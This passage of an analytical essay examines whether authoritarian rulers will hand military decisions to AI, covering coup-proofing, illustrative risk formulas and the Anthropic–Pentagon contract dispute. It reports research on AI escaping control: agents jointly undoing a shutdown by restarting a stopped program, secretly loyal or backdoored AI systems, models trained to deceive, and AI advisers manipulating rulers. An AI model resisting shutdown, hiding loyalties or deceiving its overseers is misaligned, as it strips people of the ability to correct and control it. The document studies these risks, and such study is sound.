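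The Soviet Union shows that an authoritarian government can want a computer's advice on whether to start a war. The Kremlin had the KGB develop a program, VRYAN, to compare Soviet and American strength and notify the leadership when it would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. This precedent only partly supports the thesis. Soviet leaders wanted the program because they feared the United States, and VRYAN is not evidence that they distrusted their own generals.

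Where a ruler first deploys AI could help distinguish these motives. A ruler who wants faster decisions would start with air defence and cyber defence, where seconds count. One who doubts his officers' competence would buy planning and training software for the staffs he thinks weakest, and one who fears a coup would start with the units near the capital. Real purchases will rarely fit a single motive so clearly, because the same command system can serve all three.

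### Soldiers who will not shoot

The remaining motive concerns the people who carry out orders. Heather Roff described it in a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, which discussed rulers who might use autonomous weapons against their own populations.

Roff starts from the work of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who argue that leaders survive by satisfying a winning coalition, the group whose support keeps them in office. Repressive rulers must also satisfy the people who carry out the repression, who want pay and status and may be corrupt or change their minds. A ruler with armed machines linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity would not have to pay the machines or win them over to a new policy, and he could use them to frighten the members of his coalition instead of rewarding them.

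One objection is that rulers need bureaucracies, and bureaucracies consist of people who want something in return. Roff accepts this but replies that every system of oppression so far has relied on humans, so the past may be a poor guide. That is reasonable, but it does not show that machines can do the bureaucrats' work. Another objection is that people eventually rise up against terror. Roff answers that whether they do depends on the ruler's technology and his access to natural resources or foreign aid. Roff presents all of this as hypothetical.

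A reader's comment under the post describes a more modest and more convincing version. Riot-control robots might still need human operators, but fewer than the soldiers they replaced. The operators could sit unarmed in a few buildings, where a few armed loyalists would watch them and everything they did would be digitally recorded. This would ease the shortage of trustworthy people that Quinlivan found in Iraq and Syria. If remote control let 1,000 operators do the work of 10,000 soldiers (an invented ratio), a community of just over 7,000 people could supply them, whereas supplying the soldiers would take a community of more than 70,000.

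Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, considers the extreme case, in which robots fully replace soldiers and obey one person. Even dictators now depend on other people, whose reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. Such robots would remove that check. In one of the paper's scenarios, a head of state insists during an international crisis that new military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first, and in some situations the robots obey illegal orders. In a personalist regime, the ruler and the law would rarely conflict, because the law is usually whatever the ruler wants it to be.

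Forethought describes AI that surpasses the best human experts and can also do soldiers' physical work, far beyond anything that existed in April 2025. However, the argument does not require a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene, and a ruler might likewise defend himself with a small force of machines in the capital.

The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* supports this case by retelling an old story about weapons and politics. Armoured horsemen suited autocracies until guns gave the advantage back to large numbers of ordinary men, and knights could no longer reliably put down peasant revolts. If machines make large numbers of men unnecessary again, rulers will need their consent less.

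These arguments may overstate how much soldiers' refusal limits rulers today. The Romanian army's refusal brought down Ceaușescu in 1989. But earlier that year, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the PLA's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law against the protesters. His superiors replaced him, and his army went in under other officers and took part in the killing. A military court sent Xu to prison for five years.

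Aurel Croissant, David Kuehn and Tanja Eschenauer studied forty cases of mass nonviolent protest against authoritarian regimes in their 2018 article *Mass Protests and the Military*. In nearly half of them, the army repressed the protests. The next most common outcome was a shift of loyalty to the opposition, which was strongly correlated with the ruler's departure. There were six outright coups. An authoritarian ruler who calls out his troops against a crowd therefore takes a serious risk, and a force that was certain to obey would be very valuable to him.

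### Does an unpopular regime have more reason to automate?

Greater public distrust of a government will make it want machines more only if its soldiers share that distrust and its ruler expects them to act on it. The ruler must also prefer machines to older remedies, such as better pay or guards from a loyal minority.

Surveys can help only with the starting point, and even that is hard, because people in a dictatorship may be afraid to tell a stranger what they think. Researchers try to get around this with list experiments. They show one random group of respondents a list of, say, three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the government". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60 per cent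 support the government. Only the few respondents who agree with everything or nothing on the list reveal their personal opinions.

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick found in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) that more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50 and 70 per cent in list experiments, which are designed to hide individual answers. They consider this range an upper limit, since some respondents may not believe that the list protects them.

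Surveys can show that many people hide their opposition, and roughly how many, but they do not show what soldiers think. Rulers guard against coups partly by making sure that the soldiers who matter are unlike the public, as with Asad's Alawites or the tribes in the Saudi National Guard, so civilian opinion may be a bad guide to soldiers' opinions. Surveys also do not show what the ruler believes about his soldiers, which would drive his decision.

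China also fits poorly with the view that low public trust is the cause. It is investing heavily in military AI even though somewhere between half and nine-tenths of its people support the government, depending on how support is measured. A proper test would compare automation in more and less trusted autocracies, controlling for wealth and foreign threats. Horowitz, Roff and Forethought do not attempt this, so the claim that unpopular regimes will automate their armies remains an inference. It is most plausible for crowd control at home. Breaking up demonstrations does not require a machine to determine whether a foreign frigate is hostile, so a ruler could very much want machines for the first task without wanting them for the second.

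### How safe the machine would have to be

The earlier formula for the guardianship dilemma gives some idea of how demanding the substitution thesis is. It adds the danger from outsiders, t(1 − c), to the danger of a coup, kc. With the same invented numbers, the ruler's better choice under a serious threat (t = 0.3) was the competent army, with a total danger of 0.21. Under a slight threat (t = 0.1), it was the weak army, with a total danger of 0.14.

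Now suppose that a machine with a competence of 0.7 replaces the officers completely. It will not plot against the ruler, so the coup term disappears. In its place comes f, the risk that he falls because the machine makes an error, or because someone hacks it or captures control of it. His risk is then

t(1 − 0.7) + f

Under the serious threat this is 0.09 + f, so the machine beats the better army only if f is below 0.12. Under the slight threat it is 0.03 + f, and f must be below 0.11. Because the machine is worse at fighting than the competent army, f under the serious threat has to be about a third lower than that army's coup risk of 0.18.

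Paine's argument that competent armies may stand aside makes the machine more attractive. Under the serious threat, that argument left the ruler with the weak army, at 0.26, so he can accept an f of up to 0.17, assuming the machine always fights for him.

Rulers have little basis for estimating f. They can study hundreds of past coup attempts to see how armies turn on governments, but there is no comparable record for automated forces. Failures of automated forces may also be larger. Human plotters have to win over officers a few at a time, and any officer may inform on them, but Forethought points out that an attacker with a big advantage in cyber capabilities might find weaknesses in many military systems at once. It also worries that the machines could be secretly loyal to someone else, most likely an executive of the company that developed the AI.

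Switching to machines could itself provoke a coup. De Bruin's findings suggest that regular officers resent new rival forces enough to attempt one, and they might feel the same about software that makes them unnecessary. In the United States such resentment takes a milder form. Horowitz's 2018 article describes an air force led by fighter pilots that was slow to invest in uncrewed aircraft. It also cites bureaucratic resistance as the reason the military failed to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself.

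All this assumes that the officers are gone. Bresnick and colleagues describe a more likely near-term case, in which weak officers stay and rely on decision-support systems. Suppose the software raises the weak army's competence in war from 0.4 to 0.7. The coup risk stays at 0.08 unless the software also makes the army better at staging a coup, in which case the risk rises to 0.14.

| Arrangement | Serious threat (t = 0.3) | Slight threat (t = 0.1) |
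|---|---|---|
| Better of the two armies, no machine | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Machine replaces the officers | 0.09 + f; better if f is below 0.12 | 0.03 + f; better if f is below 0.11 |
| Weak army with software that is no help in a coup | 0.17 + f; better if f is below 0.04 | 0.11 + f; better if f is below 0.03 |
| Weak army with software that helps in a coup | 0.23 + f; never better | 0.17 + f; never better |

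If a ruler still has his officers, the AI has to be far safer before he gains from using it, and if it helps coup plotters as much as military planners, even a perfect system leaves him worse off. The exception is a ruler who has already purged his competent officers and cannot quickly replace them. Under the serious threat, his alternative to the software carries a risk of 0.26, so he could accept an f of up to 0.09 if the software is no help in a coup, and up to 0.03 if it is. On these numbers, the thesis fits best where a ruler has purged his competent officers and then faces a dangerous enemy.

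Whether command software would help in a coup depends largely on what it covers. A live map of the garrison around the capital would be far more useful to plotters than one of an enemy fleet. A ruler could limit what each officer sees, but that would continue the old habit of stopping units from sharing information, and his forces would lose some of the competence he bought the software to get.

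## The case that authoritarian rulers will keep decisions in human hands

A ruler who replaces his officers with software no longer has to worry about their ambitions, but he then depends on a system he may not be able to control. Those who expect rulers to keep decisions in human hands think this is enough to deter him. In their view, he would rather decide himself, or leave decisions to people he can frighten, than rely on a machine he cannot question, even if the machine would decide faster and better.

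In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema Magazine, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that autocrats have always feared a powerful subordinate more than a democratic revolution. No Roman emperor fell to such a revolution, he says, but generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. In his view, a dictator who brings AI into his regime acquires a subordinate far more powerful than himself, with no chance of controlling it. He advises rulers like Vladimir Putin not to rush to embrace AI.

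This is a warning, not a prediction that rulers will hold back. In another talk, Harari says that algorithms could take over far more easily in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy, and that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among those at the top. Fear alone isn't enough to stop rulers from delegating either. They have always given armies to generals who might kill them, because they had no better choice. The view that rulers will keep decisions in human hands therefore holds only if they fear the machine more than they fear their officers.

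### A subordinate nobody can punish

A dictator might keep decisions in human hands because the threat of punishment, which he uses to control officers, does not work on AI. In Feaver's theory, officers obey because they expect punishment if they don't, and few people can punish as harshly as a dictator. A colonel who ignores an order may lose his life, and his family may suffer too. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal theorist Scott Veitch argues that sanctions neither motivate autonomous AI nor affect it, and compares applying the law to it with reading a criminal statute to a horse. Veitch is writing about legal accountability in general, but he thinks authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies.

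A ruler can also ask an officer why a ship looked hostile, compare the answer with a rival service's report, and threaten to punish the officer for lying. A program may give an explanation too, but the ruler cannot easily tell whether it describes how the program reached its answer, and he cannot get a better explanation by threatening the program.

Supporters of the substitution thesis can answer part of this. A ruler needs punishment to control people whose interests differ from his, but a program that recognises ships has no interests, and engineers can retrain it if it makes mistakes. This answer is convincing for narrow software, but less so for AI agents that carry out long tasks and may take steps nobody asked for.

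Harari also worries that an AI adviser could very easily manipulate a ruler, even one who keeps every formal power. Courtiers have long known how to manipulate a paranoid autocrat, and whoever controls him controls his empire. If Harari is right, a ruler who wanted to keep control would have to be wary of decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. The PLA's thousands of procurement requests suggest that China's leaders are not that wary, so the view that rulers will keep decisions in human hands is more plausible as a claim about who formally decides than about who influences the decision.

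### From generals to engineers

Even if an AI system does exactly what it is told, the ruler still has to worry about who can give it orders.

The naval commander used to decide whether to fire on the unknown ship approaching the base or let it through. Once the ruler delegates that decision to AI, several other people each hold part of that power. Engineers choose the examples from which the recognition model learns what a hostile ship looks like. Other engineers send out updates, which can change the model's behaviour after the ruler's experts have tested it. Technicians run the data centre and the networks, administrators manage the accounts that determine whose orders the system accepts, and someone can switch the system off.

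Automation moves the guardianship dilemma from generals to engineers. The ruler needs engineers good enough to run his defences, but they may also be good enough to turn those defences against him. He cannot avoid this risk by hiring incompetent ones, because the system would then fail in a war.

The new version may be worse in one respect, because someone who controls the software of many units at once may need far fewer accomplices than officers plotting a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over an automated army, including backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyberattacks. A foreign enemy would find a cyberattack especially attractive, because he could use it to control the weapons as well as disable them.

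The builders could also plant disloyalty long before a system reaches the army. Forethought describes a chief executive who secretly makes one generation of AI systems loyal to himself and has it build the same loyalty into the next, until the army is using systems loyal to him. In April 2025 Forethought judged that this would still be very difficult to do unnoticed in a prominent system. Developers could already train models to deceive their users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expected the danger to grow as AI took over AI development and fewer people oversaw it.

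### What it takes to control the builders

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) observes that states remain legally accountable for military action but increasingly rely on companies for computing power, models, data infrastructure and interfaces. A dictator can nationalise a company or jail its owner, but he may then get worse technology.

Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that highly competent outside experts give a government better results but are hard to control, and that tighter control tends to make them less useful. The government wants to prevent experts from doing poor work (shirking) and from developing or using technology in ways it does not want (slippage), such as letting a rival state obtain the technology. Johansen and Kruck expect the government's methods to depend on how fast the technology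 is changing and how intense the rivalry with other powers is.

| Technological change | Rivalry | Expected method of control | Period in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | The state and companies pool their skills | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Voluntary guidelines with little enforcement | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | The state builds its own expertise | Mid to late 2010s |
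| Strong | Strong | Binding rules, monitoring and sanctions | Early 2020s |

The evidence comes from American policy on autonomous weapons, and each period fits the theory, though the failures are more informative. Under the looser approach, the US Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Pentagon leaders found the arrangement hard to oversee, and the programme was cancelled. When the Pentagon then tried to build its own expertise, private firms outbid it for talent. By 2023 industry was producing more than 70 per cent of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems.

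The test covers only four periods in one country, and the classification of one is debatable. Johansen and Kruck treat the mid to late 2010s as a time of slower technological change, largely because patenting levelled off. Yet those years included AlphaGo's victory and the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If those advances count as strong change, the theory predicts binding rules for a period when the Pentagon was mainly building its own capacity.

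Johansen and Kruck think China's government probably faces the same trade-off despite the state's large role in the economy, but they offer no evidence. Their view seems reasonable, since political interference could damage a laboratory much as coup-proofing damages an army. American contractors have built the wrong things, or built them badly, but they have not tried to remove a president. The American record therefore supports the claim that builders are hard to control, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would threaten a ruler.

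### Stopping a system that runs itself

A ruler might accept these risks if he could always shut the system down. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, analyse how a shutdown could fail. They imagine five AI agents that help to run military computing infrastructure, each with a narrow and legitimate job such as scheduling work, defending against cyberattacks or keeping services available. The government orders one program to stop. No agent can undo the order alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can, by combining actions that the rules allow, even if none of the agents intends it. For example, an agent whose job is to restore interrupted services could restart the program after other agents have changed the conditions under which restarts are allowed.

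If someone notices the restart and orders another stop, the agent can restart the program again. Stopping the program for good requires removing the agent's ability to restart it, which also blocks some legitimate work.

Sahoo and Shenk derived these results by hand for one invented system, ran no experiment and make no claims about political outcomes. The closest real case they cite is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through shared infrastructure and pooled their discoveries. Sahoo and Shenk see this as evidence that agents can coordinate through shared systems, but not as evidence that they can take control of them.

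The paper concerns constitutional governments, but its conditions for effective control would apply to a dictator too. He needs an accurate picture of what is happening, a way to give orders that the system will recognise, and prompt execution. He also needs at least some evidence of the result from people or instruments outside the system, and he has to trust them. A supplier or a faction can also keep full control of agents after the lawful government has lost control of them, which is the outcome a personalist ruler would fear most.

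A ruler could control military AI much as Saddam and Asad controlled their armies, by buying systems from rival suppliers and giving a separate team the power to shut each one down. The systems would probably coordinate poorly, as rival forces do, because suppliers who distrust one another have little reason to share data.

### When the ruler commands the units himself

A ruler who distrusts both officers and machines may do best to command units directly with the help of AI. Decisions would then stay in human hands but pass from the officers who make them now to the ruler.

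Harari describes a hypothesis that centralised control might work better with AI than it used to. Officials at the centre of the Soviet Union made bad decisions because they could not process all the information that reached them. AI tends to improve with more data, so concentrating information in one place might now be an advantage. Harari also gives the main objection, which is that AI makes mistakes too and a dictatorship has no mechanism for correcting them.

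China provides the clearest evidence that authoritarian rulers will keep decisions in human hands. PLA doctrine prescribes mission command, under which a commander sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it. But Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, finds that Xi has concentrated decisions in his own hands and insists on party discipline, both of which conflict with this doctrine.

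New technology seems to be strengthening the Chinese military's habit of centralising decisions. Advanced command systems let leaders in Beijing follow tactical situations closely, which encourages them to micromanage, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Junior officers know that Beijing can see what they see, so they pass decisions upwards to avoid political risk. PLA analysts recognise that an enemy could disrupt the communications these systems depend on, but they appear to prefer giving senior officers better information to giving junior officers more freedom.

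China's leaders could still change course. Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* summarises a study of their options. If they gave junior commanders more power without improving their skill and discipline, those commanders might act more aggressively and make war more likely. The leaders might instead keep tight control and make more use of "skip echelon", bypassing the chain of command to send orders straight to lower-level units.

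The Chinese evidence supports centralisation more strongly than it supports machines taking over command, but most of it is outsiders' interpretation, and more frequent use of skip-echelon command is only a possibility. The Russian evidence is mixed. Bharadvaj and Woods saw centralised command in Ukraine, but the Svod system may shift decisions to lower levels of command.

Direct command also has practical limits. A ruler who cannot study every decision needs staff or software to choose which ones reach him, and making that choice carries some of the power he took from his officers. If an enemy cuts his communications, officers who have grown used to waiting for orders will have to act without them. He could prepare for this by authorizing them in advance to act on their own (predelegation), especially if he fears a decapitation strike, but that would give away the authority he had worked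 to collect.

### Why a ruler might delegate anyway

Supporters of the substitution thesis can accept that power moves to engineers and still think the ruler gains, because a few engineers are easier to watch than a large officer corps. In the earlier example, a ruler under serious threat gained from replacing his officers if f, the risk that the machine failed or someone captured it, was below 0.12. Suppose that ten engineers could each take over the system alone, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. (These numbers are invented too.) The chance that at least one of them does is

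1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

This leaves very little room for ordinary errors, and with 13 engineers the risk passes 0.12. But if any change to the system requires two engineers to act together, the risk with ten engineers falls to about 0.004. This requirement might therefore protect the ruler more than years of purges would.

That low figure assumes that the engineers turn against the ruler independently. If they share an employer, they may turn together, and the security chief who watches them has access to them all and could attempt a coup, as Nazim Kzar did.

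Even so, engineers could be a smaller problem for a ruler than officers are. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out, automation weakens the limits that security forces place on a government. A dozen engineers might sabotage an army, but they cannot easily replace it in the streets. A ruler can also pay them well and house them under guard, which he cannot do for every officer whose loyalty matters.

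The other reply is that war may move too fast for the ruler to decide everything himself. He can limit his loss of control by letting machines fire at missiles out at sea while requiring a human order before any armed unit near the capital acts. Such exceptions are compatible with the retention view as long as they stay few, but they will cover most of the war if fast weapons become the normal way to fight.

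### Telling the two views apart

How a ruler assigns authority and what he does with his officers would be more useful evidence of whether he will keep decisions in human hands than AI purchases or official statements, which cannot settle the question. War on the Rocks counted 153 articles in the PLA's newspaper in 2025 that asserted the human commander's final authority, up from 45 in 2018, but these articles do not show that officers follow the rule.

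| What to look for | Expected if rulers substitute AI for officers | Expected if rulers keep decisions in human hands |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of purged officers | Software takes them over | The ruler or his loyalists take them over |
| Approval of attacks | Fewer attacks need a person's approval | Approval moves to a higher rank |
| Forces near the capital | The ruler automates them early | The ruler automates them last |
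| Loss of communications | Weapons go on selecting targets | Weapons wait for orders |
| Officer training | Spending falls as the software improves | The ruler keeps training officers and watching them |

How a weapon is set to behave when it loses communications may be the most revealing evidence, because the ruler has to decide in advance whether to trust the machine when he cannot intervene. Foreign governments rarely see these settings, though they might learn about them from exercises, accidents or captured equipment. Even then they could misread them, because a drone that keeps attacking after an enemy jams its link may show only that its designers expected jamming, as designers in democracies also do.

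## The case that the type of regime matters less than it seems

Jamming gives governments a reason to delegate attacks to software whether or not they distrust their officers. Russian forces often cut the link between a Ukrainian pilot and an attack drone, so some drones now carry software for the last kilometre. If the link fails, the software finds a permitted type of target and continues the attack. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons, calls this an absolute necessity for armies that face heavy jamming.

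Those who think regime type matters little argue that jamming, fast missiles, large volumes of sensor data and fear of rivals push every armed force to automate. Horowitz says about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Many of these weapons are defences like the Phalanx, a ship's gun that an operator can switch to automatic when too many missiles arrive at once.

In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. They describe American and Chinese forces using AI for similar purposes, including planning and simulated battles. They also find some overlap in the principles that China, India, Britain and the United States profess, but think the four countries will apply them quite differently.

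Elected governments are hurrying to bring AI into their militaries. In June 2026, President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, on a timetable described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). But two armies can buy the same system and give it very different amounts of authority, so similar purchases only modestly support the view that regime type matters less than it seems.

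### Good data and clear judgement

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay gives a reason why institutions might matter more than regime type. Lindsay divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI does the prediction, which means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of a ship. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome matters. For example, a forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, data and judgement become more valuable, because a prediction is of little use without them.

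The unknown ship approaching the naval base shows the difference. Let p be the chance that it is hostile, H the harm if a hostile ship gets through, and T the harm of sinking a trawler by mistake. Firing does less harm on average when

p > T / (T + H)

As an invented example, suppose two navies use the same software, and it estimates a 0.4 probability that a vessel is hostile rather than a trawler. If one government thinks sinking a trawler is as bad as failing to fire on a hostile vessel, it should fire only when the probability is above 0.5, so it holds fire. If the other thinks sinking a trawler is only a quarter as bad, its threshold is 0.2, so it fires. Regime type could therefore affect who gets killed even if every navy bought identical software.

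Lindsay argues that good data and clear judgement are rare in war. Wars are infrequent and unlike one another, enemies deceive and adapt, and the people running a war disagree about its aims. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, and Lindsay finds all of them hard to meet in war. Even the easiest to meet, that the task tolerates error, does not hold in nuclear operations and hostage rescues. Another condition, that the task needs no long chains of reasoning, has dated, because AI now handles such reasoning far better than it did when Lindsay was writing, soon after ChatGPT appeared. But an AI that reasons better still cannot tell a navy what its government wants, and better reasoning only partly makes up for missing data about an enemy.

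An older case supports Lindsay's caution. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could test its software realistically before the war it was meant for. Programmers had made other military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Lindsay expects automation to work best in routine, rule-bound tasks such as logistics and administration, and armies that use AI to depend more on skilled people who can adapt it.

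Autocracies don't obviously have worse data. The PLA is short of combat data, but so are many democracies, and Russia has been collecting it in Ukraine. Coup-proofing is a bigger handicap. A ruler who stops units from sharing information deprives his software of data that his army already has, and technicians who fear punishment for taking the initiative will be slow to repair the software.

A dictator wants an army that wins but cannot overthrow him, and he is unlikely to write the second aim into a software specification. He may therefore have less of an advantage in judgement than his power to set goals without asking anyone suggests. These handicaps should be worst under personalist rulers, though they also vary within a regime, as Saddam's Republican Guard showed. Lindsay makes an exception for repression at home, where AI should suit autocracies very well because the government has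 plenty of surveillance data and its members agree that the regime must survive.

### What the American rule does

The Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does less than its wording suggests, so it is weak evidence that democracies are much more cautious about delegation. Horowitz explains that the directive containing it governs how the Pentagon develops and fields autonomous weapons. The duty to involve people in decisions to use force comes from separate policy and from the laws of war, which require commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. These duties apply to all weapons, from bows and arrows to drones.

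Schneider asks what use such rules are if a defence secretary tells commanders to ignore them and no inspector general is there to object. Horowitz replies that the problem would then be the Pentagon not following the law, not AI. That is true, but it gives considerable support to the view that regime type matters. China and Russia have accepted many of the same laws of war, so any American advantage must come from the institutions that make officials obey them.

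Horowitz worries less about drone swarms than about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust it too much, because the training and procedures that restrain operators in the field don't necessarily apply to them. A president could make this mistake as easily as a dictator. Congress has begun to respond. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

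### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an American company could limit how the Pentagon used its AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to describe what happened next. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

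Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit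 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

The majority's reasoning resembles the fear that the retention view attributes to dictators: that whoever builds the machine can make it act against the ruler's wishes. An elected government responded to this fear by demanding full control and punishing the supplier that refused. This supports the view that regimes differ less than people think.

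The rest of the story supports the view that the type of regime does matter. Anthropic publicly refused, sued the government and won one of its two cases. The litigation also made public some of the emails between the company's chief executive and a Pentagon undersecretary, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic*. Chinese law, by contrast, compels companies to cooperate with state security organs on request, as Mishra and colleagues note.

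Still, the courts have not preserved Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude, and it has other suppliers. The dispute is also poor evidence about delegation. Horowitz says the Pentagon was not, as far as he knows, asking for autonomous weapons run by language models. He also says Anthropic objected because its technology was not ready, not because it opposed such weapons in principle.

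### What makes American officers trust AI

A government can order its officers to use AI, but they may not trust it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In this conjoint experiment, each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. A computer randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the casualties, the regulation and which other countries used it. Officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

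Because the features vary at random, comparing averages isolates the effect of each one. Fully autonomous systems had an average trust score of 0.59, while systems that shared control between human and machine averaged 0.68, so full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
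| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy | Shared control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

Whether China or Russia used the technology made no clear difference to officers' trust in it. If rivalry made officers more willing to rely on AI, its use by an adversary should have raised their trust, but some said they felt less confident because the adversary might also know how to counter it. This weakens the third position only partly, since governments rather than officers decide what to buy. The officers' caution also had limits. They rated their trust in even fully autonomous systems above the middle of the scale, and they trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control.

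The results are weaker evidence about strategic decisions than Lushenko suggests. The officers judged a technology used by an army already at war, and they read how many people it would kill or save, which a leader deciding whether to start a war would not know. The survey also measured stated trust without the pressure of a crisis, so experiments on automation bias, which observe what people do with a machine's advice, are a better guide to behaviour. All the officers were American, so although international regulation made them trust AI more, the survey cannot show whether it would matter to officers who serve a dictator.

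### Who notices the mistakes

Democracies and autocracies might automate to the same degree and still differ in how they find errors. Israeli officers reportedly approved Lavender's targets in haste, which fits the third position well, but outsiders know this largely because insiders talked to journalists. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the US military's dealings with AI companies, which The Intercept sued to obtain. A veteran of a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan could publish *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an argument for human judgement, on the website of an institute at West Point, the US Army's academy.

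Openness can make democracies look worse than they are. If journalists expose ten errors in one army and none in another, the second may have made fewer or hidden more. Counting known failures would therefore be a misleading way to compare regimes, however well each army investigates its own.

Thumfart (2023) argues in *The democratic offset* that open disagreement can be a military advantage. The title alludes to the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, which sought a technological lead over China and Russia. Thumfart starts from the worry that autocracies can collect data on their citizens without restriction and use the resulting AI to tighten their control. In Thumfart's view, democracies should respond by making greater use of their citizens' freedom to argue and take part.

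Thumfart's argument depends on the duty of soldiers to disobey illegal orders. They can fulfil it only if their society lets them form their own judgement and act on it, so putting a human in the loop achieves less where refusal is very dangerous. The imprisonment of Xu Qinxian, the Chinese general who refused to enforce martial law, illustrates this danger. Thumfart adds that a society whose members think differently from one another can react more flexibly to surprises. A ruler who coup-proofs his army gives up much of this flexibility.

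This is a plausible account of why democracies might do better, but Thumfart does not measure whether they do. Arguing also takes time, which an air-defence crew does not have. As Thumfart recognises, fully autonomous forces would not disobey anyone, however unjust the war. A democracy that took people out of the loop would therefore lose much of the advantage Thumfart hopes it has.

### The missing comparison

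To settle how much regime type matters, researchers would need data from many countries over many years on who or what decides at each step from sensing to firing. They could then test whether democracies automate differently from other states with similar wealth, foreign threats, combat experience and coup-proofing.

Some of the data already exists. Geddes and colleagues classified autocracies up to 2010, and De Bruin collected data on rival security forces. Data on how much authority each army gives its software would be much harder to collect, because governments keep this secret. Lushenko notes a lack of evidence even on how soldiers' trust in AI varies between cultures, which should be easier to study. A study of senior British officers found that they weighed largely the same considerations as American officers, but both countries are democracies. Researchers could try the same survey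 at a Chinese or Russian staff college if the government allowed it, but officers there might give the answers they thought were safe.

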